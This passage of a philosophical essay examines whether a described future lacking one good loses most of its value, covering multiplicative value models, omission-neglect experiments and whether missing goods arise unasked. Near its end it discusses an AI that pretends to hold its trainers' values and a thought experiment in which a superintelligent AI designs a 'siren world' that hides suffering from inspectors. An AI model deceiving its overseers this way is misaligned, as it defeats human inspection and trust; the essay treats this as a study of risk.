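The results depend heavily on N. In this table, the expected value and the 99.9th percentile for five factors come from Moorhouse and MacAskill, and the other figures follow from the same assumptions.

| Number of factors | Expected value | 99.9th centile | Share of futures at least half as good as the 99.9th centile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.96 | 17% |
| 5 | 0.03 | 0.48 | 1.6% |
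| 10 | 0.001 | 0.05 | 0.4% |

Nothing about a future settles how many factors there are. Friendship could be one factor or three (close friends, neighbours and colleagues). If friendship scores 0.5, splitting it into three factors that each score 0.5 reduces its contribution to the product from 0.5 to 0.125, though nobody's life has changed. With a hundred factors, a future that scored 0.95 on every one would have a value of about 0.006. This looks like a fault in the formula, since a future that does so well on every factor is surely excellent.

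Carl Shulman, commenting on MacAskill and finm's summary, argued that if the future's value is the product of very many factors, then whatever anyone improves, many others will still be wrong and the result will still be an extreme failure. Raising the future's value tenfold might only take it from 10^−10 of the optimum to 10^−9. Far more is at stake in worlds where value is less fragile and people can get nearly everything right.

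MacAskill replied that it depends on the number of factors: "If 100, then yes. If 5, then maybe not." He suggested that one could try to make a difference in worlds where society has already got all but one of the factors right. An evaluator reading about four excellent scores may be in that position, and noticing the one gap could be very valuable, whereas noticing one gap among ninety-six would hardly help.

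#### Taking the root

The dependence on N comes partly from using the plain product. An alternative is the *geometric mean*, which for five factors is the fifth root of the product. It ranks futures in the same order, because a larger product has a larger fifth root, and it is still 0 if any factor is 0. But when no factor is 0, the two measures can give very different values. If four factors are 0.95 and the fifth is 0.1, the product is 0.08 and the geometric mean is 0.61. In the toy model with five factors, the expected value is 0.03 with the product and 0.40 with the geometric mean.

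The two formulas rank guaranteed futures in the same order, so they can differ only in how they rank gambles. Somebody may accept that goods multiply, in the sense that a total absence of one ruins everything, and still deny that a future with a little of it is nearly worthless. To get the low numbers of the plain product, they would also have to be willing to risk a decent future for a small chance of a much better one. Moorhouse and MacAskill's own intuitions about the Common-sense utopia are against taking that gamble, though they reject those intuitions on reflection.

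#### Factors that move together

The toy model also treats the factors as independent, but some goods tend to come together. A society that has worked out how to make people free may also be good at making them happy. Moorhouse joined the exchange with Shulman to point to a passage elsewhere in the series explaining that more correlation between the factors can dramatically raise the expected value of the future without raising the expected value of any single factor. In the extreme case, where all five factors always have the same score, the expected value is one sixth, more than five times the figure for independent factors.

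What we can infer about an unreported good also depends on how the goods are correlated. If the five scores always matched, four reports of 0.95 would mean that the fifth was also 0.95, and the omission would do no harm. But goods can compete for time and resources, in which case high scores on four of them may be a reason to worry about the fifth.

### When goods can replace one another

People often trade one good for another. A monk gives up family life for contemplation, and a scientist sees less of her friends to finish her experiments. Neither life is almost worthless. This counts against the minimum, under which curing every disease would add no value to a future whose music was poor, and against a product in which every factor can fall to 0.

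A product can allow for such trades if some factors have a floor above 0. Suppose friendship's factor runs from 0.6, for no friendship at all, to 1, because a hermit's life can be worth living. If the other four factors are each 0.95, a future without friendship is worth 0.49 and one with perfect friendship is worth 0.81. Losing friendship then removes 40 per cent of the value, which is serious but less than half. Conscious experience might keep a floor of 0. With floors, a person can say that one good is indispensable without saying so of every good on the list, and the second premise becomes a separate claim about each good.

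There is also a danger of counting the same good twice. MacAskill has since proposed a theory in which variety matters for its own sake, in Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026). He objects that almost every existing impartial theory of how good a population is would favour endless galaxies containing, in the words of Forethought's newsletter, "nothing but the same blissful experience". In his response to comments on the draft, he explains that under his theory the value of a life depends partly on how many relevantly similar lives already exist. Near-duplicates add less and less, and their total contribution approaches a limit.

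*The Reified Referent*, a forum post on this theory, objects that a measure of people's welfare already includes any enjoyment they get from novelty and surprise. Multiplying a happiness score by a novelty score could likewise count a future's dullness against it twice. That leaves only variety that nobody feels to be valued separately, and the post quotes the philosopher Elliott Thornley's complaint that "no one benefits from this variety". MacAskill answered that he was not claiming each person in the more varied world was better off. Anyone who thinks a good must be good *for* someone will find that answer unsatisfying.

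If the theory is right, a future of identical lives lacks nearly all the value of the best possible future. It is still worth something, because the first copies count and the later ones don't reduce that value. So a future that lacks one good can lose most of its value without that value falling to zero.

The Cosmos Institute's *Optimization and its Discontents* rejects scoring variety. Following Wilhelm von Humboldt and John Stuart Mill, it argues that other goods need variety to arise. People find out what is worth wanting by living differently from one another and comparing the results, and no theorist can work this out for them in advance. In a future without variety, the other scores might therefore not stay at 0.95 for long. That could help an evaluator, since the loss would eventually show up in dimensions that the description does report. But a society that had stopped discovering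 new goods would also miss some that nobody had thought of and so nobody could score.

### Fussy and easygoing views

Moorhouse and MacAskill sort moral views by how hard they make it to reach a mostly-great future. Assuming that people try no harder than today to bring about the best outcomes, a *fussy* view counts very few of the likely futures as mostly-great, say fewer than 1 per cent, while an *easygoing* view counts many. The toy model with five factors is borderline by the 1 per cent threshold. About 1.6 per cent of its futures are mostly-great if the best feasible future is at the 99.9th centile, and about 0.6 per cent if it is at the 99.99th, where the essay's definition puts it.

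They conclude that most plausible views are fussy. But a view can be fussy for reasons unrelated to a missing dimension. On a *linear* view, twice the resources used equally well produce twice the value. Some 20 billion galaxies are within reach, so an ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve one 20-billionth of the possible value. On such a view, the Common-sense utopia has only a tiny fraction of the best future's value, even if it lacks nothing except size. Its description mentions this limit, giving the population as a hundred billion.

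A second reason for fussiness, which is easier to overlook, is that the best experiences may be far better than almost all others, as Moorhouse and MacAskill argue. In one survey they cite, more than half of the respondents rated their most intense experience as at least twice as intense as their second most intense. A description that calls people happy can be true without ruling out that their experiences fall far short of the best ones. In that case the good is present, but there is much less of it than there could have been.

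*Bounded* views set a limit on how much value a future can have. They seem more forgiving, because a civilisation that uses its resources inefficiently can make up for it by using more of them. In the fuller discussion in *Better Futures*, the collected edition of the series, MacAskill (2025) says that whether these views are more forgiving depends on how they treat bad things.

Suppose a view sets a low limit on the value that goods can add, so that a single solar system of flourishing people gets at least halfway to it. Suppose also that the view adds up goods and bads separately, with the same limit for each. If a civilisation spread across 10^22 stars devotes one part in 10^22 of its resources to something bad, that is one solar system's worth of bad. This is enough to cancel at least half of the greatest possible good, so the future is no longer mostly-great. On this view, an evaluator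 should worry less about a missing good than about suffering the description leaves out.

The toy model cannot represent futures worse than extinction, because its factors never go below 0. Moorhouse has said that the series left negative futures aside to keep the argument focused, and that he does not think they are very unlikely or unimportant.

If the view instead subtracts the bads from the goods before applying the limit, it is easygoing. MacAskill and Moorhouse think this version has an odd consequence, which they call scale-tipping. A future with millions of galaxies of goods and bads in exact balance would be as worthless overall as extinction, but adding one small utopia around a single star would make the whole future mostly-great.

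OscarD suggested a version that avoids this, which multiplies average welfare by a function of population size that rises more and more slowly. MacAskill replied that the economist Yew-Kwang Ng had already proposed the basic idea, and that it does avoid scale-tipping. But he thought it had other problems, in particular that it would probably make near-term extinction look good in expectation, because the worst futures would count for so much more than the best. This view is easygoing even though it multiplies two factors, so multiplying doesn't by itself make a view fussy. Welfare of 0 gives a value of 0 whatever the population, but once there are many people, having fewer than the ideal number lowers the value only slightly.

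Moorhouse has also been more open to easygoing views than the essay's conclusion might suggest. In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, a question-and-answer session on the Effective Altruism Forum, he described some he considers coherent. For instance, a person might want only that their own part of the universe be as they like it and that the rest be free of anything morally repugnant. He grants that the series gives reasons to doubt such views but considers them "not totally doomed".

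An evaluator who can't decide between fussy and easygoing views might average them. MacAskill and Moorhouse give an example with three views that are equally likely to be right. The Common-sense utopia scores 0.8 on two of them and 0.0001 on the third, so its average is 0.53, just above the threshold for a mostly-great future. They warn that this result depends on arbitrarily treating the distance from extinction to the best feasible future as equally large on all three views. On the methods of comparison they find most plausible, more is at stake on the unbounded view, so it should have more influence. Someone torn between the average and the product faces the same problem. Averaging 0.76 and 0 gives 0.38, but this makes sense only if a full point on one scale matters as much as a full point on the other.

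### Far below the best, or worthless

"Most of the value is gone" can mean that the future falls far short of the best one humanity could have reached, or that little in it is worth having. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue mainly for the first. In the discussion thread, Moorhouse warned of a "missing mood" in the way the series measures value. Our own world with all the harm and pain removed might achieve only about a hundred-thousandth of what was possible. That may sound barren, but the joy, freedom and discovery in such a world would be real, and it would be far better than the world today.

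One participant in the thread therefore questioned the point of aiming for a target that people will probably miss. A society might do better to move steadily towards futures that are very good in absolute terms and fairly easy to reach. An evaluator likewise needs to compare a future with its alternatives. Approving a future worth 0.05 is a terrible mistake if refusing it would lead to one worth 0.5, but no mistake if refusing it would lead to extinction.

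In *Value is Fragile*, Yudkowsky makes the stronger claim that losing just one dimension of value would leave the future worth nothing, for some dimensions though not all. Conscious experience is the best candidate. A hedonist has to agree that a future without it would be worthless, and so does anyone who thinks achievement and knowledge are worth having only if there is someone to have them. Moore would have said that such a future had lost nearly all its value.

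Novelty and agency are more doubtful cases. An evaluator may be dismayed by a hundred billion people reliving one perfect afternoon and still prefer it to an empty universe. That preference is compatible with the second premise, which requires only that most of the value is lost. A more telling choice is between the repeated afternoon and a coin toss, where one outcome is the same people leading lives with novelty and the other is nobody existing. An evaluator who prefers the coin toss accepts the premise for novelty. Choosing the afternoon means rejecting the premise, though the evaluator could still think the loss is grave.

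## Why people rarely notice what a description omits

An evaluator who believes that a future without conscious experience would be worthless can still approve such a future if they never think to ask whether anyone in it feels anything. Since the 1970s, psychologists have studied how often people make this kind of mistake, mostly by giving them an incomplete description of something ordinary, such as a car or a camera, and checking whether they allow for the missing part.

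### The car that would not start

Engineers use a diagram called a *fault tree* to work out how a system might fail. The failure is at the top, its main causes branch off below, and each of those divides into more specific causes. One tree from the 1970s traces how nuclear waste buried in a salt mine might escape, for instance through a volcanic eruption or careless drilling. The tree is a description of the mine's dangers, so anyone who judges the mine by it will underestimate the danger if the engineer forgot a branch. In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) tested whether people can tell how much is missing from such a tree.

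The study used a tree diagram of reasons a car might fail to start. It had six named branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, other engine problems and mischief) and a seventh for "all other problems". Ninety-three students saw the full tree, while two smaller groups, of 29 and 26, saw trees that left out three of the named branches. Everyone imagined 100 trips delayed by a car that would not start and estimated how many of the delays each branch caused. Participants were warned that the named categories probably did not cover every possibility.

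A student who allowed for the missing branches would have added their share to "all other problems". The students with the full tree attributed 19.5 of the 100 delays to the starting system, 14.4 to the ignition, 5.1 to mischief and 7.8 to all other problems. The group that did not see the first three of these branches should therefore have attributed 46.8 to "all other problems", but they attributed only 14.0. The figures below are from a later chapter by the same researchers, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980), in *Facts vs. Fears*, except for the last column, which is calculated from the others.

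| Group | Branches cut | "Other" on the full tree | What "other" should have been | What it was | Share of the missing delays moved to "other" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | Starting, ignition, mischief | 7.8 | 46.8 | 14.0 | 16% |
| Students | Battery, fuel, engine | 7.8 | 61.1 | 22.7 | 28% |
| Mechanics | Starting, ignition, mischief | 6.0 | 44.1 | 21.5 | 41% |

The students gave most of the delays from the missing branches to the branches they could still see. The number they attributed to the battery, for example, rose from 26.4 to 43.2 out of 100. In a second study, people who saw a tree with branches removed also thought a car was less likely to fail to start. This is closer to an evaluator's mistake, because an evaluator has to reach an overall verdict and doesn't usually divide a total among causes.

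The mechanics had about fifteen years' experience on average. Slovic and colleagues describe them as almost as insensitive to the cuts as ordinary people, though their results were a little better than that suggests. With the same three branches cut, the mechanics moved only 41 per cent of the missing delays to "other", compared with 16 per cent for the students. The comparison is rough, because only 13 mechanics saw the full tree and 16 the cut one.

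The "should have been" column is based on the answers of people who saw the full tree, not on garage records. Those answers may also be wrong, because naming a cause can make it seem more common than it is. The experiment therefore shows that two groups who should agree do not, but it doesn't show which is closer to the truth. The disagreement is still a problem for anyone who relies on descriptions, because it means a reader's judgment depends on which branches somebody happened to draw.

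### Forgetting, misfiling and trusting

In *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, Russo and Kolzow (1994) tested three explanations for people's low estimates of "all other problems". They varied how credible the story behind the tree was, and separately observed people coming up with causes of the fault.

The first explanation is *availability*. People tend to judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind, and someone looking at a tree with no ignition branch has nothing to remind them of spark plugs. The second is *ambiguity*. A person may think of a thief who drains the petrol tank, find no branch for mischief, and stretch "fuel system" to cover the theft. The third is *credibility*. People who believe that a competent person drew the tree may reasonably conclude that any cause it leaves out is rare.

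Someone evaluating a description of a future could make any of these mistakes, and each has a different remedy. The engineer who approved the friendless settlement needed a reminder about friendship. A reader who assumes that "healthy" includes having friends needs the describer to define the word. A reader who trusts the describer to have mentioned everything important needs to know how the describer chose what to mention.

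It is hard to separate the three explanations by comparing experts with novices. Ofir (2000), in *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, found that people who knew more about the subject were less biased by a tree with branches removed, although they still did not fully adjust for what was missing. Availability would explain this, because experts can recall more causes without help. But so would the other two explanations, because experts also know better which heading a cause belongs under and have less need to trust whoever drew the tree.

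### Omission neglect

Consumer researchers have studied *omission neglect*, people's tendency to judge from the information they are given without allowing for what is missing.

In 1992 David Sanbonmatsu, Frank Kardes and Paul Herr had people rate a camera after reading about either a few or many of its good features. Those who read about only a few had less reason to be enthusiastic, since the camera's other features might be poor. Yet people with little or moderate knowledge of cameras rated it about as highly, and as confidently, in both cases, even though they considered the omitted features important. They gave more moderate ratings only when the researchers made them aware that the description left out something important. People who knew a lot about cameras were less easily impressed.

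In three further experiments, reported in *Overestimating the Importance of the Given Information in Multiattribute Consumer Judgment*, Sanbonmatsu, Kardes and colleagues (2003) looked for the reason people overlook what a description omits. They suspected that readers take their idea of what matters partly from the description itself, rather than bringing a fixed set of standards to it. If so, the description will seem to cover most of what matters.

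#### Bicycles

In the first experiment, 171 students read four comments about the Brand H touring bicycle. Half the descriptions covered its cornering, comfort, frame strength and styling, and the other half its gears and brakes, warranty, weight and ride. After 90 seconds the researchers took the description away and asked each student to list the four to eight features that matter most in judging a bicycle. The question was about bicycles in general, so the comments a student had read should not have affected the answer.

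On average, students listed 2.25 of the four features they had read about and 1.23 of the four they had not. They listed more of the features they had read about whether the comments were favourable, middling or unfavourable.

The researchers also gave the students a short test on bicycles. The 91 who knew least listed an average of 2.31 features from their own description and 1.00 from the other one. The 18 who knew most listed 2.22 and 1.78, a difference that could be due to chance. Sanbonmatsu and colleagues conclude that only experts were fairly even-handed.

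The experts' even-handedness is less reassuring than it sounds, because it came mainly from those who had read *unfavourable* comments. On average, they listed more features from the description they had not seen (3.00) than from their own (1.57). Experts who had read favourable comments listed 2.38 of the features they had read about and 1.25 of the others, much like everyone else. With only 18 people spread over three versions, these averages are very unstable, as the researchers acknowledge. But the argument here concerns favourable descriptions, and for those this experiment gives no sign that expertise helps. The camera study is better evidence that it does.

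#### Two cars

In the second experiment, 83 students read a transcript of an invented radio programme promoting cars. They all read about Brand A, which cost under $12,000 and had three good features, including a peppy engine and a fine repair record. Thirty-seven of them also read about Brand B, which cost the same and had six good features that were missing from the description of Brand A.

The students then rated Brand A on two scales from −4 to +4. Those who had read only about Brand A gave it 1.29 on average, and those who had also read about Brand B gave it 0.66. When the students listed what matters in a car, those who had read only about Brand A favoured its three features, while those who had read about both cars favoured neither car's features over the other's.

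The researchers mention that Brand A may simply have looked worse beside a better car. But the effect of the second car was no longer statistically significant once they took account of which features each student had listed as important. This supports the idea that students had learned from Brand B what to look for, though a correlation of this kind cannot prove it.

#### A short list and a full list

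The third experiment resembles the one with the fault tree. Ninety-eight business students read about three good features of a car. They then divided 100 per cent among the features on a list according to how much weight each deserved. Some had a short list with only those three features and a line for "all other attributes". Others had a full list of nine features and the same final line. Price was excluded because everybody cares about it.

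Students who saw the full list, which named most of the features the description left out, gave the omitted features 65.3 per cent of the weight. Students who saw the short list, which named only the three described features, gave the omitted features 19.2 per cent, although the instructions expressly asked them to consider features that were not on the list.

Students with the short list rated the car at 1.65, and students with the full list rated it at 0.31. (The paper's sentence reporting these ratings gives them in the wrong order. It also says that the full list lowered ratings, and students who put more weight on the described features rated the car more highly, so the 1.65 must belong to the short list.) The students saw the list after reading the description, so a reminder can work even if it comes late, as long as it comes before people make their judgment.

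The evidence about why the ratings fell is weaker here than in the second experiment. Among students with the same list, those who gave the described features more weight tended to rate the car more highly, but this could have been due to chance.

The students whose ratings had come down did not report significantly less confidence than the others in either of the two car experiments. Asking evaluators how sure they are may therefore be a poor way to find out whether they have noticed that something is missing.

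A rating of 0.31 is still slightly favourable. That seems about right for a car, since the features nobody mentioned are probably average. It would be much too generous for a future in which one missing good could remove most of the value. An evaluator who holds the multiplicative view of that future has to find out whether an unmentioned good is present, because slightly lowering the rating is not enough.

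### Where readers get their standards

According to Sanbonmatsu and colleagues, many people have only a general sense that various features of a thing matter and don't know how much weight to give each one. The features they have just read about then come to mind first and seem important. The engineer who approved the friendless settlement would fit this account. He thinks friendship, food and safety from radiation all matter, but he has never ranked them, and the description reminded him of only some of them.

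Memory researchers have found that showing people some items from a set can make the others harder to remember. If the same holds for values, a reader could name fewer of the goods a future needs after reading a partial description of it than before.

Readers may also judge by resemblance. A car with three excellent features looks like a typical good car, so a reader forms a high opinion of the whole without adding up its features. This seems especially likely with descriptions of the future, because most readers already have a picture of a utopia, with clean cities, forests and contented people. Two or three familiar details may be enough to call up the whole picture, including friends the description never mentioned.

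Another explanation draws on the philosopher Paul Grice's argument that people in conversation normally assume the speaker is trying to be truthful, informative and relevant. A student who reads about the frame of a bicycle might sensibly infer that frames matter, because otherwise the writer would not have mentioned them. On this account, the students drew a reasonable conclusion about the writer rather than failing to pay attention.

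Sanbonmatsu and colleagues doubt that this is the whole explanation. They point out that the instructions asked for up to eight features when the description listed only four, which implied that others might matter. They also find it unlikely that novices would assume the speaker was being cooperative and experts would not. The second point is less convincing. Experts can make the same assumption but have less use for it, because they already know what makes a good bicycle and don't need to infer it from what other people mention.

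Even if Grice's account were the whole explanation, it would not make unmentioned losses any safer. The inference is sound only when the speaker knows what the listener cares about. Katja Grace's well-meaning genie is as cooperative as a speaker could be, and its owner would still be wrong to conclude that anything it left out was unimportant. (What a reader should conclude when the speaker has something to gain from silence is a separate problem, which economists study with models called disclosure games.)

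Sometimes people do think about a missing feature and fill it in themselves. *The influence of positive affect on sensitivity to important omissions* (2022), a report of four experiments on mood, distinguishes this from inattention. Some people proceed as if they had the full information, while others assume that whatever is missing resembles what they have read, as when a buyer expects a beautiful product to work well. A reader who made this second error about the friendless settlement would think of friendship, then reason that such healthy and cheerful people must have friends. That could be a good inference if goods tend to come together, but the reader makes it without checking whether they do.

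People's tendency to fill in what a description omits seems to get worse with time. *The benefits of deciding now and not later* (Hernandez, Costa Filho and colleagues, 2023) describes a 1991 experiment in which people read favourable information about how a bicycle rode and handled, but nothing about how long it would last. Those who judged its durability a week later thought it more durable, and were more confident about it, than those who judged it straight away. By then they no longer realised that they had been told nothing about durability. An evaluator who votes months after reading a description may likewise remember a promise that the describer never made.

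### Distant and abstract judgments

Many psychologists hold that people think about distant things more abstractly than near ones. For example, someone might think of a holiday next year as a rest, but think about passports and a taxi if the holiday is tomorrow. Pfeiffer, Deval and colleagues (2014), in *Effects of Construal Level on Omission Detection and Multiattribute Evaluation*, tested whether this affects what people notice. Across several studies, people were more likely to detect missing information without prompting when the judgment was near than when it was distant. People were also more likely to detect it if they were in a concrete rather than an abstract frame of mind, or if they habitually thought of actions in concrete terms. Those who noticed more gave more moderate ratings.

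Pfeiffer and colleagues found that abstract thinkers were worse at noticing missing features, both primary and secondary. Earlier findings had suggested that abstract thinking might at least help people keep track of the essentials, so that they overlook only minor gaps.

This effect matters here because descriptions of the far future are about as distant and abstract as descriptions get. They concern people who will live centuries from now, perhaps on other planets, and consist largely of words like "flourishing", "diverse" and "free". If the effect extends that far, people are worst at noticing omissions in the descriptions where the most is at stake. But judging a civilisation is very different from judging a purchase, and an effect found between near and distant purchases may grow, level off or disappear over a thousand years.

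The finding also suggests that an evaluator could look for omissions by making the future concrete. "The settlers flourish" is too general to prompt many questions. Trying to write out one settler's Tuesday, from getting up to going to bed, would soon lead the evaluator to ask, as the woman in the earlier example did, whom the settlers have dinner with. But the evaluator may answer from imagination, picturing four friends round the table without noticing that the description never mentioned them. The exercise is therefore useful for producing questions, but the answers have to come from somebody who knows.

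### Comparisons and visible gaps

The second car lowered the rating of the first because its description mentioned different features. Someone comparing two futures could benefit in the same way if one description mentions friendship and the other does not. But if both descriptions omit friendship, nobody would notice that it was missing. Two descriptions written by the same person under the same headings are likely to have the same gaps. Comparing a description with the reader's own life works better, because that life includes friends, surprises and feelings whether or not anybody wrote them down.

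Comparing options also creates a problem. *The Effects of Incomplete Information on Consumer Choice* (Kivetz and Simonson, 2000) reports studies with about 3,000 people recruited at an airport and a science museum. Respondents chose between pairs of incompletely described options, such as health clubs. In each pair, both descriptions gave a value for one attribute, but only one description gave a value for each of the others.

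People gave too much weight to whatever attribute the two options shared. When the shared attribute changed from pair to pair, they could prefer club A to B, B to C, and C to A. They also interpreted the gaps to suit the choice they were already leaning towards. If the driving time to club A is unknown, for example, people tend to treat that as a minor matter when A is ahead on the shared attribute and as a serious objection when A is behind.

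These respondents could hardly have overlooked the gaps, because the researchers had told them that some information might be missing and marked each missing value with a dash or the words "Information Unavailable". An evaluator therefore has to judge how much an omission matters as well as notice it. Someone who already likes a future may see that its description omits friendship and decide that this doesn't much matter. People were less susceptible to this if they considered how important each attribute was before choosing, or if they enjoyed thinking hard.

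Marking gaps can still help. Hernandez and colleagues describe an experiment by Gunasti and Ross in which people chose between products set out in a table. When each product had one value missing, people felt less certain and more often put off the choice. An omission is easier to see as an empty cell in a table than in a well-written paragraph. But somebody has to think of the missing good to give it a row. The full list in the third experiment likewise worked because the researchers had already thought of the nine features. People asked to list their own objectives often leave out ones that they later agree are important, so evaluators may not be able to supply the rows by themselves.

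The benefit of learning what to look for seems to fade with time. In three experiments, Hernandez and colleagues had people learn about a product's relevant features and then choose between incompletely described options, either immediately or a week later. In the first experiment, 114 students began by rating the importance of six attributes of a cable television package. After a week, people were less able to detect missing information, felt more confident, and put off the decision less often. An evaluator who draws up criteria at the start of a long review would do well to reread them on the last day.

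The 2022 experiments on mood, which had 476 participants in total, suggest that a good mood can help people notice what a description omits. In the first, 39 students did a word-association task with either cheerful words, such as "kittens", or neutral ones, such as "pencil". They then read an advertisement for a pen that listed four of its features. The cheerful group was less interested in buying the pen, by 1.2 points on a seven-point scale, and gave lower ratings to four features that the advertisement had left out. The two groups' ratings of the advertised features did not differ significantly. A later experiment found the effect only when the description was incomplete. However, the good mood in the first experiment came from an unrelated task, and readers whose pleasure comes from the description itself may be less inclined to look for what is wrong with it.

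### From cars to civilisations

Apart from the fault-tree research, the evidence comes mostly from studies of consumer goods, and much of it from students working for course credit. A student with 90 seconds to read about an imaginary bicycle has little reason to try hard. Someone deciding the future of a civilisation would presumably take longer and ask for advice. The results from mechanics show that professional knowledge does not eliminate the problem, but the mechanics were also only filling in a form for a researcher.

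The studies are also less independent than they may appear, because Kardes is an author of the camera study, the three experiments of 2003, the work on distance and the work on delay. Other groups studied fault trees and found much the same failure with a different method. The experiments from 2022 and 2023 apply omission neglect to mood and delay, so they extend the older studies rather than repeat them.

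Even in these experiments, people partly allowed for omissions. The students who saw the cut fault trees moved between a sixth and about a quarter of the missing delays to "all other problems". The surveys on Nozick's experience machine suggest that people can be even more suspicious when a description presents a strange way of life. Some of the students who chose reality worried that the machine might fail, although the description didn't mention this risk and its rules excluded it.

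The most serious objection to applying these results is that the missing goods may be too important to overlook. Sanbonmatsu and colleagues point out that people think of some features whether or not a description mentions them, because those features matter so much. Price is their example, and they left it out of the weighting task for this reason. If friendship, agency and conscious experience matter as much in judging a future as price does in buying a car, evaluators will ask about them too, and the results on gears and warranties don't apply.

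But importance is only part of why every buyer thinks about price. Prices also differ from one car to the next, and most buyers have at some time paid too much. The expert likewise learned about cameras by handling good and bad ones. People have learned about war, hunger, illness and tyranny in a similar way, since some societies have suffered from them and others have not, so an evaluator would probably ask about any of these unprompted. Loneliness is a middle case, because the woman who visits lonely old people has seen it often enough to ask about it and the engineer has not.

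Conscious experience has been present in every human society, so people have never had to check for it before voting, buying or emigrating, and have never regretted failing to check. Readers of a description of the future could therefore be less likely to think of it than of the water supply, even if it matters more than anything else.

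## Would the missing good turn up anyway?

The argument's fourth premise is that the process that produced the future will not reliably supply the missing good unasked. If this premise is false, an evaluator who never thinks to ask about friendship or conscious experience might be as safe as someone who buys a house without asking whether it has floors. House buyers rarely ask this, though floors matter a great deal to them, and they lose nothing by not asking because builders put floors in houses whether or not the advertisement mentions them.

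Whether the missing good would turn up anyway depends on how the future came about. If the ten thousand settlers on another planet are emigrants from Earth who chose one another as neighbours, they almost certainly have friends. If a computer searched billions of possible settlements and picked the one with the healthiest, safest and most cheerful inhabitants, the same description might fit, but we would have much less reason to assume that anyone there has a friend.

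### Goods that are useful

Some goods might appear in almost any advanced future because whoever runs it needs them. Critics of *Value is Fragile* have said this about novelty. An agent that does science or builds spaceships has to explore, and getting stuck in repetition is a common fault that keeps agents from reaching their goals. Any capable agent would therefore acquire something like boredom without anyone building it in. For example, a gold-mining machine would soon abandon unprofitable research, though it would keep digging profitable holes indefinitely.

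*Boredom, Information-Seeking and Exploration* makes a similar proposal about living things. Any adaptive organism must divide its time between *exploitation* (doing what it already knows to be rewarding) and *exploration* (trying something new in case it is better). On this account, boredom is a signal that helps manage the trade-off.

Yudkowsky had anticipated the objection in his January 2009 essay *In Praise of Boredom*. He accepts that boredom may have evolved because exploring was useful, but points out that people now want novelty for its own sake. An agent that explores only as a means will stop when exploring no longer helps. His example is an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips. At first it would put a lot of effort into looking for better methods. As the improvements got smaller, it would spend less time thinking and more time making paperclips by the best method it had found,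 over and over.

A simple model shows how early that point can come. Suppose an agent has 30,000 days left, or about 82 years. Each day it either repeats the best way of spending a day that it has found so far or tries a new one. A new way is equally likely to score anything from 0 to 1, and repeating a day doesn't lower its score. If the best day so far scores m, trying something new lowers that day's score by m − 0.5 on average and raises the score of every later day by (1 − m)²/2 on average. With nearly all its time still ahead, the agent should keep trying new things until its best day scores about 0.994. This takes about 174 trials on average, or six months, after which the agent would repeat the same day for more than eighty years.

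The model assumes that the world never changes, and critics have objected to Yudkowsky's example on similar grounds. His paperclip maker stops exploring because it has run out of things worth finding, which needn't be true of every agent. One version of the objection appeals to competition. Parrots, dogs and people get bored, while spiders, sea urchins and most fish seem not to. The animals that get bored tend to have large brains, long lives and few offspring, and to live in changing surroundings where they have to learn. As long as intelligent agents compete, they will keep changing one another's surroundings and so must keep learning. On this view, people who want a future with novelty should try to preserve competition instead of writing a list of values.

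If competition continues, it might produce the missing good, but a single AI with no rivals would not be under that pressure. Competition also rewards learning that gives an advantage, no matter who or what does it, so machines could do the exploring while people relived a perfect afternoon.

*Value is Fragile* draws the general moral that valuable things appear only because something that values them acts to create them ("No free lunch"). That is too strong, since a good can also be a by-product of something useful. On Yudkowsky's own account, the human taste for novelty arose from natural selection, a process without that taste. But a by-product is likely to last only as long as it is useful, and only in useful amounts. Nobody knows whether conscious experience is useful to the systems that would run an advanced economy, so the possibility of by-products offers little reassurance that it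 would be present, and it may be the good that evaluators are least likely to ask about.

### Goods that come with the examples

Another reason to expect missing goods to turn up is that engineers now usually train systems on examples instead of listing what they want. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, argues that this undermines the worry in *Value is Fragile*. Yudkowsky's examples show that human values do not survive having one component set to zero, just as a human face does not survive losing its nose. Yet image generators trained on photographs of faces almost never leave out the nose, although nobody tells them to include one. Grace found almost no blatantly abnormal faces on a website that displays these generated images, though she once saw one made of neon green goo.

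Someone writing down human values from memory might forget boredom, as a child drawing a face might forget the nose. Grace expects a system that has learned from plenty of examples to get many things slightly wrong instead of omitting one entirely. She doubts that such mistakes would be disastrous. People's values already differ, and she finds it hard to describe a catastrophe that would follow from, say, valuing satisfaction a little too much relative to joy.

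Her argument suggests that a system trained on accounts of a good life would probably include friendship without being asked, because friends appear in most of them. It offers less reassurance about conscious experience, which a record of a life doesn't show in the way a photograph of a face shows the nose. The record shows only what the person did and said, so a system could reproduce all of it without reproducing the experience, and nothing in the training data would reveal the omission.

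Critics have also replied that learning what people value was never the difficult part. They argue that a very capable AI will know about human values the way it knows about chemistry, and that what matters is whether it acts on them. Grace allows that a system might understand its situation and pretend to have the values its trainers wanted, in which case its real values could be almost anything.

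Another reply is that a face generator produces typical faces, whereas people want the best future they can get. Suppose someone instead searched for the picture that a program scores as most like a face. Searches of this kind have tended to produce distorted, nightmarish images. The critics think that choosing a future is more like this search than like generating a face.

Engineers can instead use the scoring program to steer a generator while keeping its pictures close to those it learned from, and the faces then come out well. But the results cannot differ much from the examples. This hardly matters for faces, but a very good future might be unlike anything in the historical record, and a system that stayed close to the record would never propose it.

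### Futures chosen for how they look

A 2014 thought experiment considers an extreme case of searching for the future that looks best. A superintelligent AI is evil, but its makers have forced it to be honest and to carry out faithfully whatever plan they approve. It can do harm only by choosing which worlds to show them, so it would design a *siren world*, which seems irresistible but conceals something hideous. The people inspecting this world have their values, their measures for summarising what they see, and every method they know for finding out what is really happening. All of these together are far simpler than a universe, so the AI has plenty of room to put suffering where they won't look.

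If a siren world is possible at all, anyone who searches every possible world for the one that best passes inspection can come across it, even without an evil AI. One might hope that real utopias would outnumber siren worlds, because it is easier to be happy than to be miserable and keep up an elaborate pretence.

The search can also go wrong without any pretence or hidden evil. A *marketing world* comes top because it looks good, and it may be poor in every respect that doesn't affect its looks. Suppose one superintelligence looks after people who are happy in their own way, while another controls puppets that it can make appear to feel anything. If an outside observer ranks the two groups on a scale that both superintelligences know in advance, the puppets will probably win, whatever the scale, because happy people don't spend their days demonstrating their happiness to observers.

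Extra checks help less than one might expect. Suppose a computer searches for the settlement with the most appealing description, and the team running it adds precautions one at a time.

1. At first there are no checks. The winner is the settlement that reads best, and friendship makes no difference unless it improves the description.
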